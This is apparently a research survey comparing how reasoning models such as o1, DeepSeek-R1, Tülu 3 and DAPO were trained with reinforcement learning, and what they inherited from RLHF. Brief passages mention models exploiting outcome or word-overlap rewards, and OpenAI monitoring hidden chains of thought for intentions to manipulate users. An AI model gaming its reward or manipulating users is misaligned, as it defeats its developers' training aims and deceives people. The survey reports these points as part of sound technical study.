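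Lightman and colleagues wanted more reliable mathematics, but they also gave a safety motive. Rewarding steps that people endorse should produce reasoning that people can follow. It also rewards good reasoning directly, whereas a model rewarded only for outcomes might learn to exploit the reward. Safety methods sometimes make a model less capable, a loss known as an *alignment tax*. Here the safer method also gave better results, so the researchers call the tax negative and suggest that developers might adopt process supervision more readily.

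### Is a step scorer a preference model?

OpenAI built the step scorer in much the same way as InstructGPT's reward model. It recruited labelers, wrote instructions for them, screened them with 30 test questions and checked their work during the project. It then fine-tuned a language model on their labels and retrained it between rounds of labeling. The paper places reward models like this one in the same line of work as InstructGPT, and notes that they can supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

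The labels mean something different, though. InstructGPT's labelers compared whole responses. A step labeler judged one step at a time, and the reward model minimised

$$-\sum_t \log p(\ell_t \mid x, y_{1:t}),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the label for step $t$ and $y_{1:t}$ is the solution up to that point. The result is a probability, so a score of 0.9 has a meaning by itself, unlike a preference score. Two careful labelers can also prefer different explanations without either being mistaken. If they disagree about whether $5x = 6x-7$ follows from the line before, one of them is wrong.

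The larger difference is that in 2023 OpenAI used the model only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Lightman and colleagues called reinforcement learning a natural next step but deliberately left it out. Strictly speaking, the project used human feedback but not preferences or reinforcement learning. In his talk, however, Lightman described the idea as doing RLHF "at that step-by-step level", so at least one of its builders saw it as an extension of the human-feedback programme.

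### What OpenAI announced

In its o1 announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI says a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught the model to use its chain of thought. The model's accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more time to think. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm, the source of the reward or the model that training started from in the announcement.

OpenAI's results for o1 show that it was still using models that score solutions. On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved an average of 11.1 problems out of 15 with one attempt at each. Voting among 64 attempts raised this to 12.5, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a "learned scoring function" raised it to 13.9. The 2021 and 2023 papers used this last procedure with much weaker models. Part of the last gain could come from having more attempts to choose from. OpenAI didn't reveal whether the scoring function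 was trained on final answers, human step labels or something else, or whether it had any role in training o1.

OpenAI's explanation for hiding o1's chains of thought is more relevant to preference learning. The company hoped to monitor the chains for signs such as an intention to manipulate the user. For that to work, it wrote, "we cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought." This is the best official evidence that a preference reward did not shape o1's reasoning. But OpenAI says in the same announcement that it taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, so some training on desired behavior evidently did affect the chain. OpenAI could also still have trained the final answer on preferences, as DeepSeek later did with R1, because the restriction covers only the chain of thought.

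In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced o3 and reported clear gains from using about ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning as before. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. OpenAI again did not describe the reward.

### The mathematics team

In his July 2023 talk, Lightman said the step-labelling project came from MathGen, a team trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. Alex Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, also named MathGen as his team in an interview with Scientific American. Lightman began his history of the field with the 2021 verifier paper, so the team saw its work as continuing from that paper.

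He also acknowledged the limits of human labels. The team had needed mathematics and physics PhD students to do the labelling, the cost grew in proportion to the number of labels, and harder problems would require people with rarer skills. He was already trying synthetic data, though he called the results inconclusive. OpenAI therefore had a practical reason to look for rewards that didn't depend on people, whatever it thought of the quality of human labels.

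Lightman, Noam Brown and Ilge Akkaya discussed the next stage soon after o1's launch, in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman, who had spent most of two and a half years on mathematics, recalled that the group had built several "bespoke systems" for it before a model trained with what became o1's method outscored them all. In its chains of thought, the model sometimes identified a mistake and backtracked, which he had not expected from a model that writes one token after another. He didn't say whether the step scorer was one of the bespoke systems, or how much of the earlier work the new method reused.

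A second strand of work on reasoning began in 2021. In the talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (El-Kishky, Ren and Parascandolo, 2024), which has the same title as the announcement, Giambattista Parascandolo showed slides from soon after he joined the company. In one example, GPT-3 had to work out the total weight of 29 bags of potatoes and another 17, at 7 kilograms each. It answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When Parascandolo asked it to think first, it worked through the steps and reached 322. This took no training, but the model's thinking was short and unreliable. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little text to imitate, and researchers hoped that reinforcement learning would let a model develop its own monologue.

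This account fits poorly with a guess, reported by CSET at the time, that OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step examples written by people. It doesn't rule out that OpenAI began training with a small set of such examples, like the one DeepSeek used for R1. Parascandolo had also contributed to MathGen's work before o1, since Lightman and colleagues thank him for helping with their collection of mathematical text.

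Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, gives the clearest first-hand account of the reward. In *Learning Powerful Models* (Kaiser, 2025), he recalled that GSM8K scores were rising far too slowly as models grew, and that this led his colleagues to reasoning models. The training he described matches RLVR. It starts from a pretrained model such as GPT-4, and the reward depends on a stored answer or a checker. The checker can also judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which suggests that the checker is sometimes a language model.

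Kaiser was simplifying for a general audience a year after o1's release, and he was describing reasoning models in general. Still, he showed o1's scores as an example of what this training achieves, and he named the need for checkable answers as its main limitation. If his description applies to o1, OpenAI's breakthrough came from the kind of reward that the 2023 paper had described as less safe.

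At the end of the same event, however, the host, Natalie Cone, said that OpenAI had started its forum within the human data team and that the first 2,000 members had contributed to post-training. She told Kaiser that some of them had contributed to what became the reasoning model, but she didn't specify what they had supplied. Ranking two responses would produce preference data, while writing a hard problem with a known answer would not.

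### What came from games

Brown had built poker programs before joining OpenAI, and the lesson he took from them was mainly that programs do better with more time to think. He told Sequoia Capital that AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds on a move and was noticeably worse than the best human players if it had to move immediately. ChatGPT answered immediately. Brown and his colleagues discussed how to get a language model to backtrack and correct itself, and decided to try letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline. The model then developed both abilities without anyone designing them in. Lightman remembered Brown repeatedly asking why they didn't let the model think for longer.

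This earlier work influenced o1, but OpenAI copied little of it. AlphaGo used its extra time for Monte Carlo tree search, which Brown pointed out doesn't work for poker. He presented o1's approach as new because it wasn't tied to one domain. Other members of the project also had backgrounds in older reinforcement learning. Kaiser had worked on Atari games in 2019, and Akkaya joined OpenAI for its robotics team.

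Jerry Tworek is the most direct link between the 2021 paper and o1, but the evidence about his role is weaker. He co-wrote that paper, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* reports that he worked on the approach known first as Q-Star, then as Strawberry and finally as o1. The episode description for Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) gives the same sequence of names, but it may not be independent confirmation, since The Decoder was reporting on that interview. The episode description for The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025) lists both pretraining and "RL/RLHF" as essential to modern reasoning models. This is hard to use as evidence because it groups RL with RLHF, and the two would need to be separated.

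Staff lists are some evidence of continuity. Nineteen people wrote the papers of 2021 and 2023, and eight of them, including Tworek, Kaiser and Lightman, are among the contributors named in the o3 announcement. That list has hundreds of names and covers work from safety to product, so it is better evidence of who stayed at OpenAI than of what they passed on to later projects. Of the people who wrote the 2023 paper, Schulman and Jan Leike have the best-known ties to early human-feedback research, and neither is on the list.

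### One programme or two

On one reading, o1 grew out of the human-feedback programme. OpenAI first trained reward models on preferences, then on judgments of single steps, and finally used what it learned to train the policy itself. Lightman's description of step-level RLHF supports this reading, as do the shared staff, the labelling operation and the scoring function that OpenAI was still using in 2024.

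On the other reading, o1 came from a separate line of work on mathematics and games at the same company. The 2021 labels came from an answer key, and the 2023 project started from a version of GPT-4 trained without RLHF. Brown drew his argument for longer thinking from Go and poker, and Kaiser describes a reward that requires an answer or a checker but no human judgment.

The second reading better explains o1's reward and long chains of thought, and Kaiser and Brown both support it first-hand. The first describes the step-labelling project well, but nobody has shown that o1's training used that project's data or reward model. There is no direct evidence for either reading on the optimiser or the software. OpenAI had been running PPO on language models since 2019, so it would be surprising if the o1 team had built everything from scratch, but this is an inference from what a sensible company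 would do.

| Undisclosed fact | Closest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| What rewarded o1 during training | Kaiser's account of stored answers and checkers | Named talk, about reasoning models in general |
| Whether a model scored o1's steps during training | A learned scoring function, used at test time | Official statement |
| Whether preferences shaped the final answers | A ban on training preferences onto the chain of thought | Official statement, silent on answers |
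| Which model training started from | Kaiser's mention of pretrained models like GPT-4 | Named talk |
| What the forum's members contributed | Cone's remark | Named talk, second-hand |
| The optimiser, any KL penalty and the code's history | None | None |

Which reading is right depends most on whether OpenAI used step scores to train o1. If it rewarded o1's individual steps with a model trained on the 800,000 human labels, human feedback helped teach o1 to reason, though those labels record correctness rather than preference. If it rewarded only final answers, the step-labelling project may have contributed little more than experience and a way to choose among finished solutions.

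## Experiments that swap or remove the inherited parts

A developer's account of a training run can show which parts the developer used, but not how the run would have gone without them. To find that out, researchers use ablations, in which they retrain a model with one part changed or removed and compare the scores. Ablations test whether the scores depend on a part, not whether that part came from human-feedback training. OpenAI has published no ablations for o1, so the evidence comes from open projects and from smaller test runs at DeepSeek.

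### Tülu 3: the same PPO with two kinds of reward

The Allen Institute for AI, which released Tülu 3 in November 2024, ran the same optimiser with both a reward model and a verifier. Its researchers took Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, fine-tuned each on demonstrations, trained it on preference pairs with DPO, and finished with RLVR. For the two smaller models, the RLVR stage used 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check.

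Lambert and colleagues list their PPO settings for the two kinds of reward side by side. These are the main settings for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Setting | With a reward model | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, for computing advantages | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Clipping parameter $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Responses per batch | 224 | 224 |
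| Penalty for an unfinished response | −10 | −10 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 4 |
| Longest response, in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Total responses | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| KL coefficients tried | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

PPO therefore needed little adjustment to work with a verifier. But the shared settings weren't necessarily the best, and later experiments showed that a $\lambda$ of 0.95 works badly for long chains of thought.

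The researchers had also compared PPO with DPO for learning preferences. PPO scored slightly lower and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. They therefore used DPO for preferences and kept PPO, the standard optimiser in RLHF, mainly for training with the newer verifier reward.

They also inherited part of their software, adapting OpenRLHF's way of dividing models among GPUs, with some GPUs reserved for generating text. For the 405-billion-parameter model, 16 GPUs generated responses and 240 updated the weights. Generating a batch took about 550 seconds, training on it took about 1,500, and copying the new weights took 25 seconds.

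### How much did the preference stage contribute?

Tülu 3's scores after each training stage give a rough idea of how much preference training and training with verifiers each added. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH and on DeepMind Mathematics, which the researchers didn't look at during development.

| Model and test | After demonstrations | After preferences | After verifier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
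| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, DeepMind Mathematics | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |

On MATH, the two smaller models gained far more from preference training than from training with the verifier. But almost none of that gain carried over to DeepMind Mathematics, so much of it may come from formatting. Lambert and colleagues concluded that their development process had overfitted to MATH to some extent, and found that extracting answers more flexibly could raise a MATH score by up to 10 points. The largest model got worse at MATH during preference training, then gained 7.4 points from only 75 updates with a verifier.

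A more direct test ran RLVR on GSM8K from two checkpoints, one taken before preference training and one after. Both reached the same reward on the training problems, but the checkpoint without preference training drifted further from its starting point in doing so and usually did worse on the test problems. The model therefore didn't need preference training to learn from a verifier, though preference training may have helped the result generalise. It's also possible that any extra training would have helped.

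Tülu 3 is weak evidence about reasoning models in one respect, because its responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, a small fraction of R1-Zero's limit. The final gains were also modest. GSM8K scores rose from 84.3% to 87.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and stayed at 93.5% for the 70-billion one.

### Two uses for a preference reward model

RLVR doesn't need a reward model to compute its reward, but Tülu 3 tested two ways of using one. Both experiments used GSM8K and six KL penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1.

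The first is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which starting the value model from a reward model instead of the policy raised the GSM8K score and the average scores across the other benchmarks. The reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. This is the clearest published case of preference data helping a policy learn from a verifier.

The preferences may not have been what helped. A language model's last layer outputs token probabilities, so a value model made from the policy needs a new, untrained output layer. A reward model has already learned to turn a response into a single number. A model trained to predict whether solutions are correct, as in Math-Shepherd, might have been an equally good starting point, but the researchers didn't try one. Training the reward model also added fairly little compute. For the final 8-billion-parameter run, it took 9 hours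 and the reinforcement learning took 65, both on eight GPUs.

The second experiment added the reward model's score to the verifier's reward. The policy did worse on GSM8K than with the verifier alone, and its average score across all benchmarks became noisier. A likely reason is that a general reward model also scores qualities such as tone and length, which don't affect whether the answer is correct.

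This result applies to reward models trained on general preferences. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* and *CodeScaler*, the reward models that outperformed a verifier were trained on correctness instead.

### Replacing the value model

DeepSeek's comparison of PPO with GRPO on MATH used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. As described earlier, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this mainly as an argument for GRPO, since PPO needs more tuning and more memory.

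In the same experiment, PPO did badly when it relied on the value model to assign credit within a response, but about as well as GRPO when it used the value model only as a baseline, which a group average can provide instead.

According to DeepSeek, most open-source versions of PPO used 0.95 as the default. This inherited setting would have made PPO perform poorly at reasoning for any developer who left it unchanged.

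Hu and colleagues found the same thing with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which kept the value model. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on about 129,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda = 1$, the average training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it rose slowly and fluctuated, and response length became unstable.

Their 32-billion-parameter model can be compared with DeepSeek's attempt to train the same base model by R1-Zero's method.

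| Model, both from Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B (GRPO) | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B (PPO) | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |

MATH500 has 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and GPQA Diamond has doctoral-level science questions. The differences are too small to show that PPO is better, especially since the two projects used different training problems, but the results show that a plain version of PPO was good enough.

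Hu and colleagues also report that they needed only a tenth as many training steps. But each of their updates used 8,192 responses, while R1-Zero's used 512. If DeepSeek also used 512 for the Qwen model, Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on more responses in total.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's value model was never trained on preference data, which seems to conflict with Tülu 3, where initializing the value model from a reward model worked best. The difference in $\lambda$ may explain this. Early errors in the value model would have biased the updates at Tülu 3's setting of 0.95 but only added noise at 1, and Open-Reasoner-Zero reduced that noise by sampling 64 responses for each prompt. None of these projects tested this explanation by repeating the Tülu 3 experiment with $\lambda = 1$.

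The size of the value model may not matter much either. To save compute, the researchers trained the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3 using a value model with 8 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the policy's size.

A carefully prepared value model can still be worth using. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes VAPO, a later PPO variant that outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on long chains of thought. Its developers trained the value model before reinforcement learning began and adjusted $\lambda$ to the length of the response.

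### Rebuilding GRPO one step at a time

DAPO's developers started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, but their first run with GRPO reached only 30% on the 2024 AIME. They then added their changes one by one.

| Training method | AIME 2024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO as first tried | 30% | |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36% | +6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% | +2 |
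| Penalize long responses gradually | 41% | +3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% | +1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% | +8 |

Of the 20 points gained, 9 came from handling responses near the length limit and 8 from discarding groups of rollouts that were all correct or all wrong. The change to PPO's clipping added 2. These numbers depend on the order in which the changes were added, because each change was applied on top of the earlier ones. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2 points is equivalent to less than one problem, even when scores are averaged over 32 attempts.

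The biggest obstacles, then, came from long responses and binary rewards, neither of which InstructGPT's developers had to deal with. With only the optimiser inherited from RLHF, the team reached less than two thirds of its final score.

Open-Reasoner-Zero makes that result harder to interpret, since it reached 48.1% from the same base model without dynamic sampling or the higher clipping limit. Its value model may have helped, but the two projects differed in many other ways. DAPO used 17,000 problems, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero used 129,000, filtered out those that were too easy or never solved, and finished with extra training on the hardest. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues got clearly worse results from training on only the 7,500 MATH problems than from training on 57,000. Better data could therefore produce much of the gain that DAPO got from better sampling.

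The two projects also used clipping very differently. *DAPO* describes 16 updates for each batch of rollouts, so clipping mattered. Open-Reasoner-Zero set $\varepsilon$ to the usual 0.2 but updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping had no effect, as in DeepSeekMath's run. Open-Reasoner-Zero's developers call the method "vanilla PPO", although clipping is PPO's best-known feature.

### ScaleRL and the choice of loss

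Most ablations consist of one run for each version, stopped when the budget runs out. A version that learns quickly can win such a test and still reach a lower final score. Khatri and colleagues dealt with this by fitting a curve to each run. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model and competition-style mathematics, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems held back from training. The curve is

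$$P(C) = P_0 + \frac{P_{\max}-P_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $C$ is the computing used so far, $P_0$ is the starting score and $P_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the run approaches. At $C_{\text{mid}}$ the run has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. Three repeated runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

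The first experiments changed one part at a time in a version of GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty. Replacing that clipping with either CISPO, which caps a token's weight but still lets the token contribute to the update, or GSPO, which uses one ratio for the whole response, raised the performance ceiling substantially. Computing the policy's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. MiniMax had introduced this fix for M1, and it is unrelated to the choice of algorithm.

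The researchers then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed the experiment, putting back one old part at a time and training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The differences between the ceilings were now all within the margin of error. With DAPO's clipping restored, the slope $B$ was 1.77, compared with 2.01 for the full recipe. If both runs had the same $C_{\text{mid}}$, the version with DAPO's clipping would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain.

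An ablation measures what a part adds to a particular recipe, so the same part can look essential in one recipe and nearly irrelevant in another. Khatri and colleagues point out that the 32-bit fix helps most with losses like GRPO's and DAPO's, which are more sensitive to numerical errors. The fix therefore helps less once the recipe uses CISPO. The early comparisons also ran for only about 4,000 GPU-hours, close to the point where the starting version became unstable, so some of the gap in fitted ceilings may reflect differences in stability.

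CISPO is closer to REINFORCE, the 1992 method, than to PPO. Its success means that reasoning models can be trained without PPO's clipping method. Training may still need to limit the effect of outdated rollouts, since CISPO caps the importance-sampling weights and ScaleRL lets the policy get no more than eight updates ahead of the text generator.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argued that GRPO should stop dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. Khatri and colleagues compared this change with the original method and with a third version that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All three performed similarly, and the researchers chose the third because it was marginally better and had a sounder theoretical basis.

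The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the coding company Cursor, goes further and calls it crucial to avoid biases that come from transforming the advantage. When training Composer 2, Cursor removed the division by response length. It also removed the division by the standard deviation, because this greatly magnifies small differences in behavior when every rollout in a group is equally correct.

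These findings are compatible because the experiments used different rewards. In the ScaleRL experiments, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a group of equally correct rollouts had advantages of zero and no score differences to magnify. Cursor also rewarded coding style, communication and brevity, so equally correct rollouts could still get different scores. Such rewards cause the same problem that GRPO has with learned reward models, even though most of Composer 2's training tasks are in software engineering, where tests can check the code.

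DAPO gained 6 points by ignoring responses that hit the length limit, but Cursor saw no benefit in small-scale tests and left the step out. Cursor's agents summarise their work and continue from the summary, so they reach the limit less often.

### Removing the KL penalty and bringing it back

*DAPO* gives an argument for dropping the KL penalty, but its step-by-step table doesn't measure the effect of removing it. The ScaleRL experiments didn't test this either, since they started without the penalty. In the best direct test, Hu and colleagues trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, one with a KL term in the loss (as in GRPO), one with a KL penalty in the reward (as in InstructGPT), and one with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its responses grew the longest. They got a similar result when they removed the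 KL term from the loss for a Llama 3.1 model that was already instruction-tuned.

Performance in mathematics does not functionally depend on the penalty. In Tülu 3, however, weakening the penalty usually lowered the average score across many kinds of task. Most such damage would not have shown up in Open-Reasoner-Zero's benchmarks. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 74.4% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 69.2% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, but the exam doesn't measure whether a model writes well or refuses dangerous requests.

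By late 2025 some developers had found reasons to keep the penalty. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single stage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports, without giving scores, that the best penalty strength varied between domains and that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

Cursor confirms in its report that it used the penalty to train Composer 2, Lambert's example of the penalty's return, but doesn't compare training with and without it. Cursor protected against instability mainly by keeping the rollouts as recent as possible, sending new weights to the text generators even in the middle of a response. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty contributed.

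Cursor and DeepSeek both had to repair the formula first. GRPO estimates the penalty at each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Suppose an older policy wrote a token that it and the reference model both gave a probability of 0.01, and the current policy gives it only 0.0001. Then $u$ is 100 and the estimate is about 94, enough for one token to outweigh thousands of others. Cursor went back to the plain logarithm, $-\log u$, which gives −4.6. DeepSeek multiplied GRPO's estimate by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old one's, which is 0.01 here, and got about 0.94. Such tokens rarely appear in short training runs that stay close to the reference model, but they do appear in long asynchronous runs.

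Other work from 2026 shows no general return to the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) penalizes drift from the initial model, but only on tokens whose advantage is exactly zero. The reward doesn't push the model in either direction on those tokens, so the penalty can preserve its earlier behavior without opposing what it is learning.

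In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term from GRPO made training collapse and raised the error rate in small models trained from scratch with a reward only at the end. That term compared the policy with the version that had just generated the rollouts. It served much the same purpose as clipping, by making it safe to reuse a batch several times. The result shows that some limit on each update can be essential, but it doesn't show whether the frozen reference model used in human-feedback training is needed.

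### Changing the loop

Training a large reasoning model by reinforcement learning consists of generating text, scoring it and updating the weights, so researchers can compare different ways of organising this work but cannot remove the system that does it.

Khatri and colleagues compared generating text in large batches with generating it continuously, and their result agrees with AReaL's. Both methods had similar performance ceilings, but continuous generation reached its ceiling with much less compute.

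Developers kept the structure of the RLHF loop but shifted most of the hardware to generating text. The largest Tülu 3 run used 16 of its 256 GPUs (6%) for generation, while a typical ScaleRL run used 64 of 80 (80%). The models and hardware differed, but much of the change reflects longer responses, which could now run to 14,000 tokens.

### Which parts training needed

The table summarizes the evidence on each inherited part. "Kept" means that reasoning projects continued to use the part, not that they couldn't have replaced it.

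| Part | What happened to it | Best experimental evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Dropped for problems with checkable answers; sometimes reused to start the value model | Tülu 3's two tests on GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic and short responses |
| Value model | Often replaced by a group average; still works well when kept | DeepSeek's PPO and GRPO comparison; Open-Reasoner-Zero's results | One small model in the direct comparison |
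| KL penalty to a frozen model | Often dropped for mathematics; kept or restored in some broader training | Open-Reasoner-Zero with and without it | No published comparison for long agent tasks |
| Clipped update | Kept, loosened, or replaced by a cap on each token's weight | DAPO's added steps; ScaleRL's comparison of losses | Little testing at scale with no limit at all |
| Generation and training loop | Kept, then made continuous | ScaleRL's comparison of two loops | Nothing to compare it with except another loop |

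Only the loop was indispensable, and it is also the inherited part least specific to human feedback. Developers could remove or replace each of the other parts and still get a model that reasoned well about mathematics, although no single experiment removed them all from the same starting point.

Most of these experiments used small models. DeepSeek's comparison, Open-Reasoner-Zero's KL test and most of the ScaleRL runs used models with between 7 and 16 billion parameters, a range in which DeepSeek's early attempts at reasoning had mostly failed. Most of the tasks were mathematical because the answers are easy to check. Several of the most relevant results, including both of Tülu 3's tests with a reward model and DeepSeek's PPO comparison, appear only as graphs, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

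The starting models are a further complication, because removing a reward model from the last stage doesn't remove whatever the policy had already learned from earlier stages or from other chatbots' text in the pretraining data. Khatri and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on written-out reasoning, using 32 billion tokens in total, and Tülu 3's policy had already learned from preference pairs.

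Accumulated know-how is even harder to remove. Tülu 3's researchers took five implementation details from earlier work on RLHF by Huang and colleagues. One was to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the policy might give a token a probability of 0.50 when the program first records it and 0.62 when training begins, although the weights haven't changed. The ratio of the second probability to the first would be 1.24, above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, so a token with a positive advantage would contribute nothing to the update. A programmer who didn't know to switch off dropout could conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't work on language models.

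No ablation has tested the value of knowing what researchers learned through RLHF. Researchers can remove the KL penalty by changing one setting, but this works only because the rest of the program already works. A fair test would give a capable team the PPO paper, a strong base model and general-purpose software, withhold everything learned through RLHF, and measure how long the team took to train a reasoning model. By 2025 it would have been hard to find a capable team that hadn't read the RLHF papers.

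## Earlier work outside human feedback: games, programs and self-taught reasoning

Researchers trained text generators on automatic scores years before InstructGPT. In 2022, one team rewarded a language model for programs that passed unit tests, and another trained a model on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. None of this work used a reward model fitted to human preferences, so it best supports the view that reasoning models resemble RLHF because both grew out of the same earlier methods. The main ideas were public by 2022, so it is unclear why reasoning models didn't appear until 2024.

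### From REINFORCE to PPO

The policy gradient behind both kinds of training is more than thirty years old. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered networks whose units choose their outputs at random. After each trial, the rule changes every weight $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \ln g}{\partial w},$$

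where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a baseline, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $g$ is the probability that the unit gave to the output it chose. Williams proved that these changes, on average, move the weights in a direction that raises the expected reward. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the terms of the formula.

Williams also covered the case that matters most for language models, in which a network acts for many steps and gets a single reward at the end. Williams suggested using a running average of past rewards as the baseline, an idea from 1984.

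REINFORCE doesn't limit how far one update can move the policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) added a limit by maximising the expected advantage while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies below a fixed value. Simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk with this method. Schulman and colleagues found it relatively complicated, and it didn't work with dropout or with a network shared between the policy and the value model. They designed PPO to be similarly reliable with simpler calculations.

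PPO was developed without human preferences or text. Its first policies were tiny, and the one for the main robot tests had two hidden layers of 64 units each. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, had the higher final score in 28, compared with 19 for PPO. PPO was appealing because it learned quickly and was easy to implement. In the month PPO was published, *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) used a version of it to train simulated bodies on many machines at once. Human-feedback researchers applied PPO to a language model two years later.

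### Word overlap as a reward

REINFORCE was the first of these methods to be used on text. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used it to train small networks at Facebook to write headlines, translate German and caption images. Researchers usually judged such systems by BLEU or ROUGE, which count the short word sequences an output shares with a reference text. Ordinary training can't maximise these scores because they have no useful derivative, but REINFORCE needs only the score itself.

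The researchers never got plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when the model started from random weights. They explained that an untrained model spreads its probability over about 10,000 words at each step, while a model trained to predict text concentrates it on about 50. For a ten-word headline, that training cuts the number of plausible outputs from $10^{40}$ to about $10^{17}$.

Their solution, MIXER, began with ordinary next-word training. It then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each output and extended it backward in stages to cover the whole text. A small linear model predicted the reward from the network's internal state to provide a baseline. This linear model was already a value model for text, and the researchers stopped its errors from changing the main network. Stiennon and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2020 when they gave their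 value model its own network.

Word overlap was a poor reward. A headline model trained on BLEU scored lower on ROUGE than one trained on ROUGE. The survey *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) reports that training on ROUGE alone raised the score but produced summaries that people found hard to read. Mixing in ordinary next-word training made them more readable. So text generators were already exploiting automatic rewards before anyone applied RLHF to a language model. When human-feedback researchers took up summarisation, they replaced word overlap with a learned score. RLVR later used automatic scores again, for tasks where a program can check the answer.

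### Unit tests as a reward

In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a reward of that kind to train CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter Salesforce model, on programming problems from the APPS benchmark. A program earned −1.0 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test, and +1.0 if it passed every test.

CodeRL's baseline was the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If this program doesn't compile and a sampled program runs but fails a test, the sampled program's reward minus the baseline is −0.3 − (−1.0) = +0.7. Training then makes the sampled program more likely even though it is wrong. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but it compares each response with a group instead of a single alternative. CodeRL's baseline came from earlier work on image captions, which also did not involve human feedback.

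Le and colleagues also trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would get. They used its predictions to weight the update for each token. The critic resembles the reward model that DeepSeek trained on compiler results two years later.

Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one attempt only slightly, from 2.00% to 2.20%, or 10 more problems out of 5,000. Used alone, it lowered the score to 1.64%, so the researchers combined it with further training on correct programs written by people. Better pretraining had already helped more, raising the same model's score from 1.30% to 2.00% by adding more Python code and practice at predicting the next token.

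CodeRL appeared four months after the InstructGPT paper and cites it, but only to suggest that reinforcement learning could also align code models with human preferences. Work on unit-test rewards continued as RLHF spread. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) generated the tests automatically and trained the critic alongside the policy. Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ in quality, and the paper reports that a critic improved training further.

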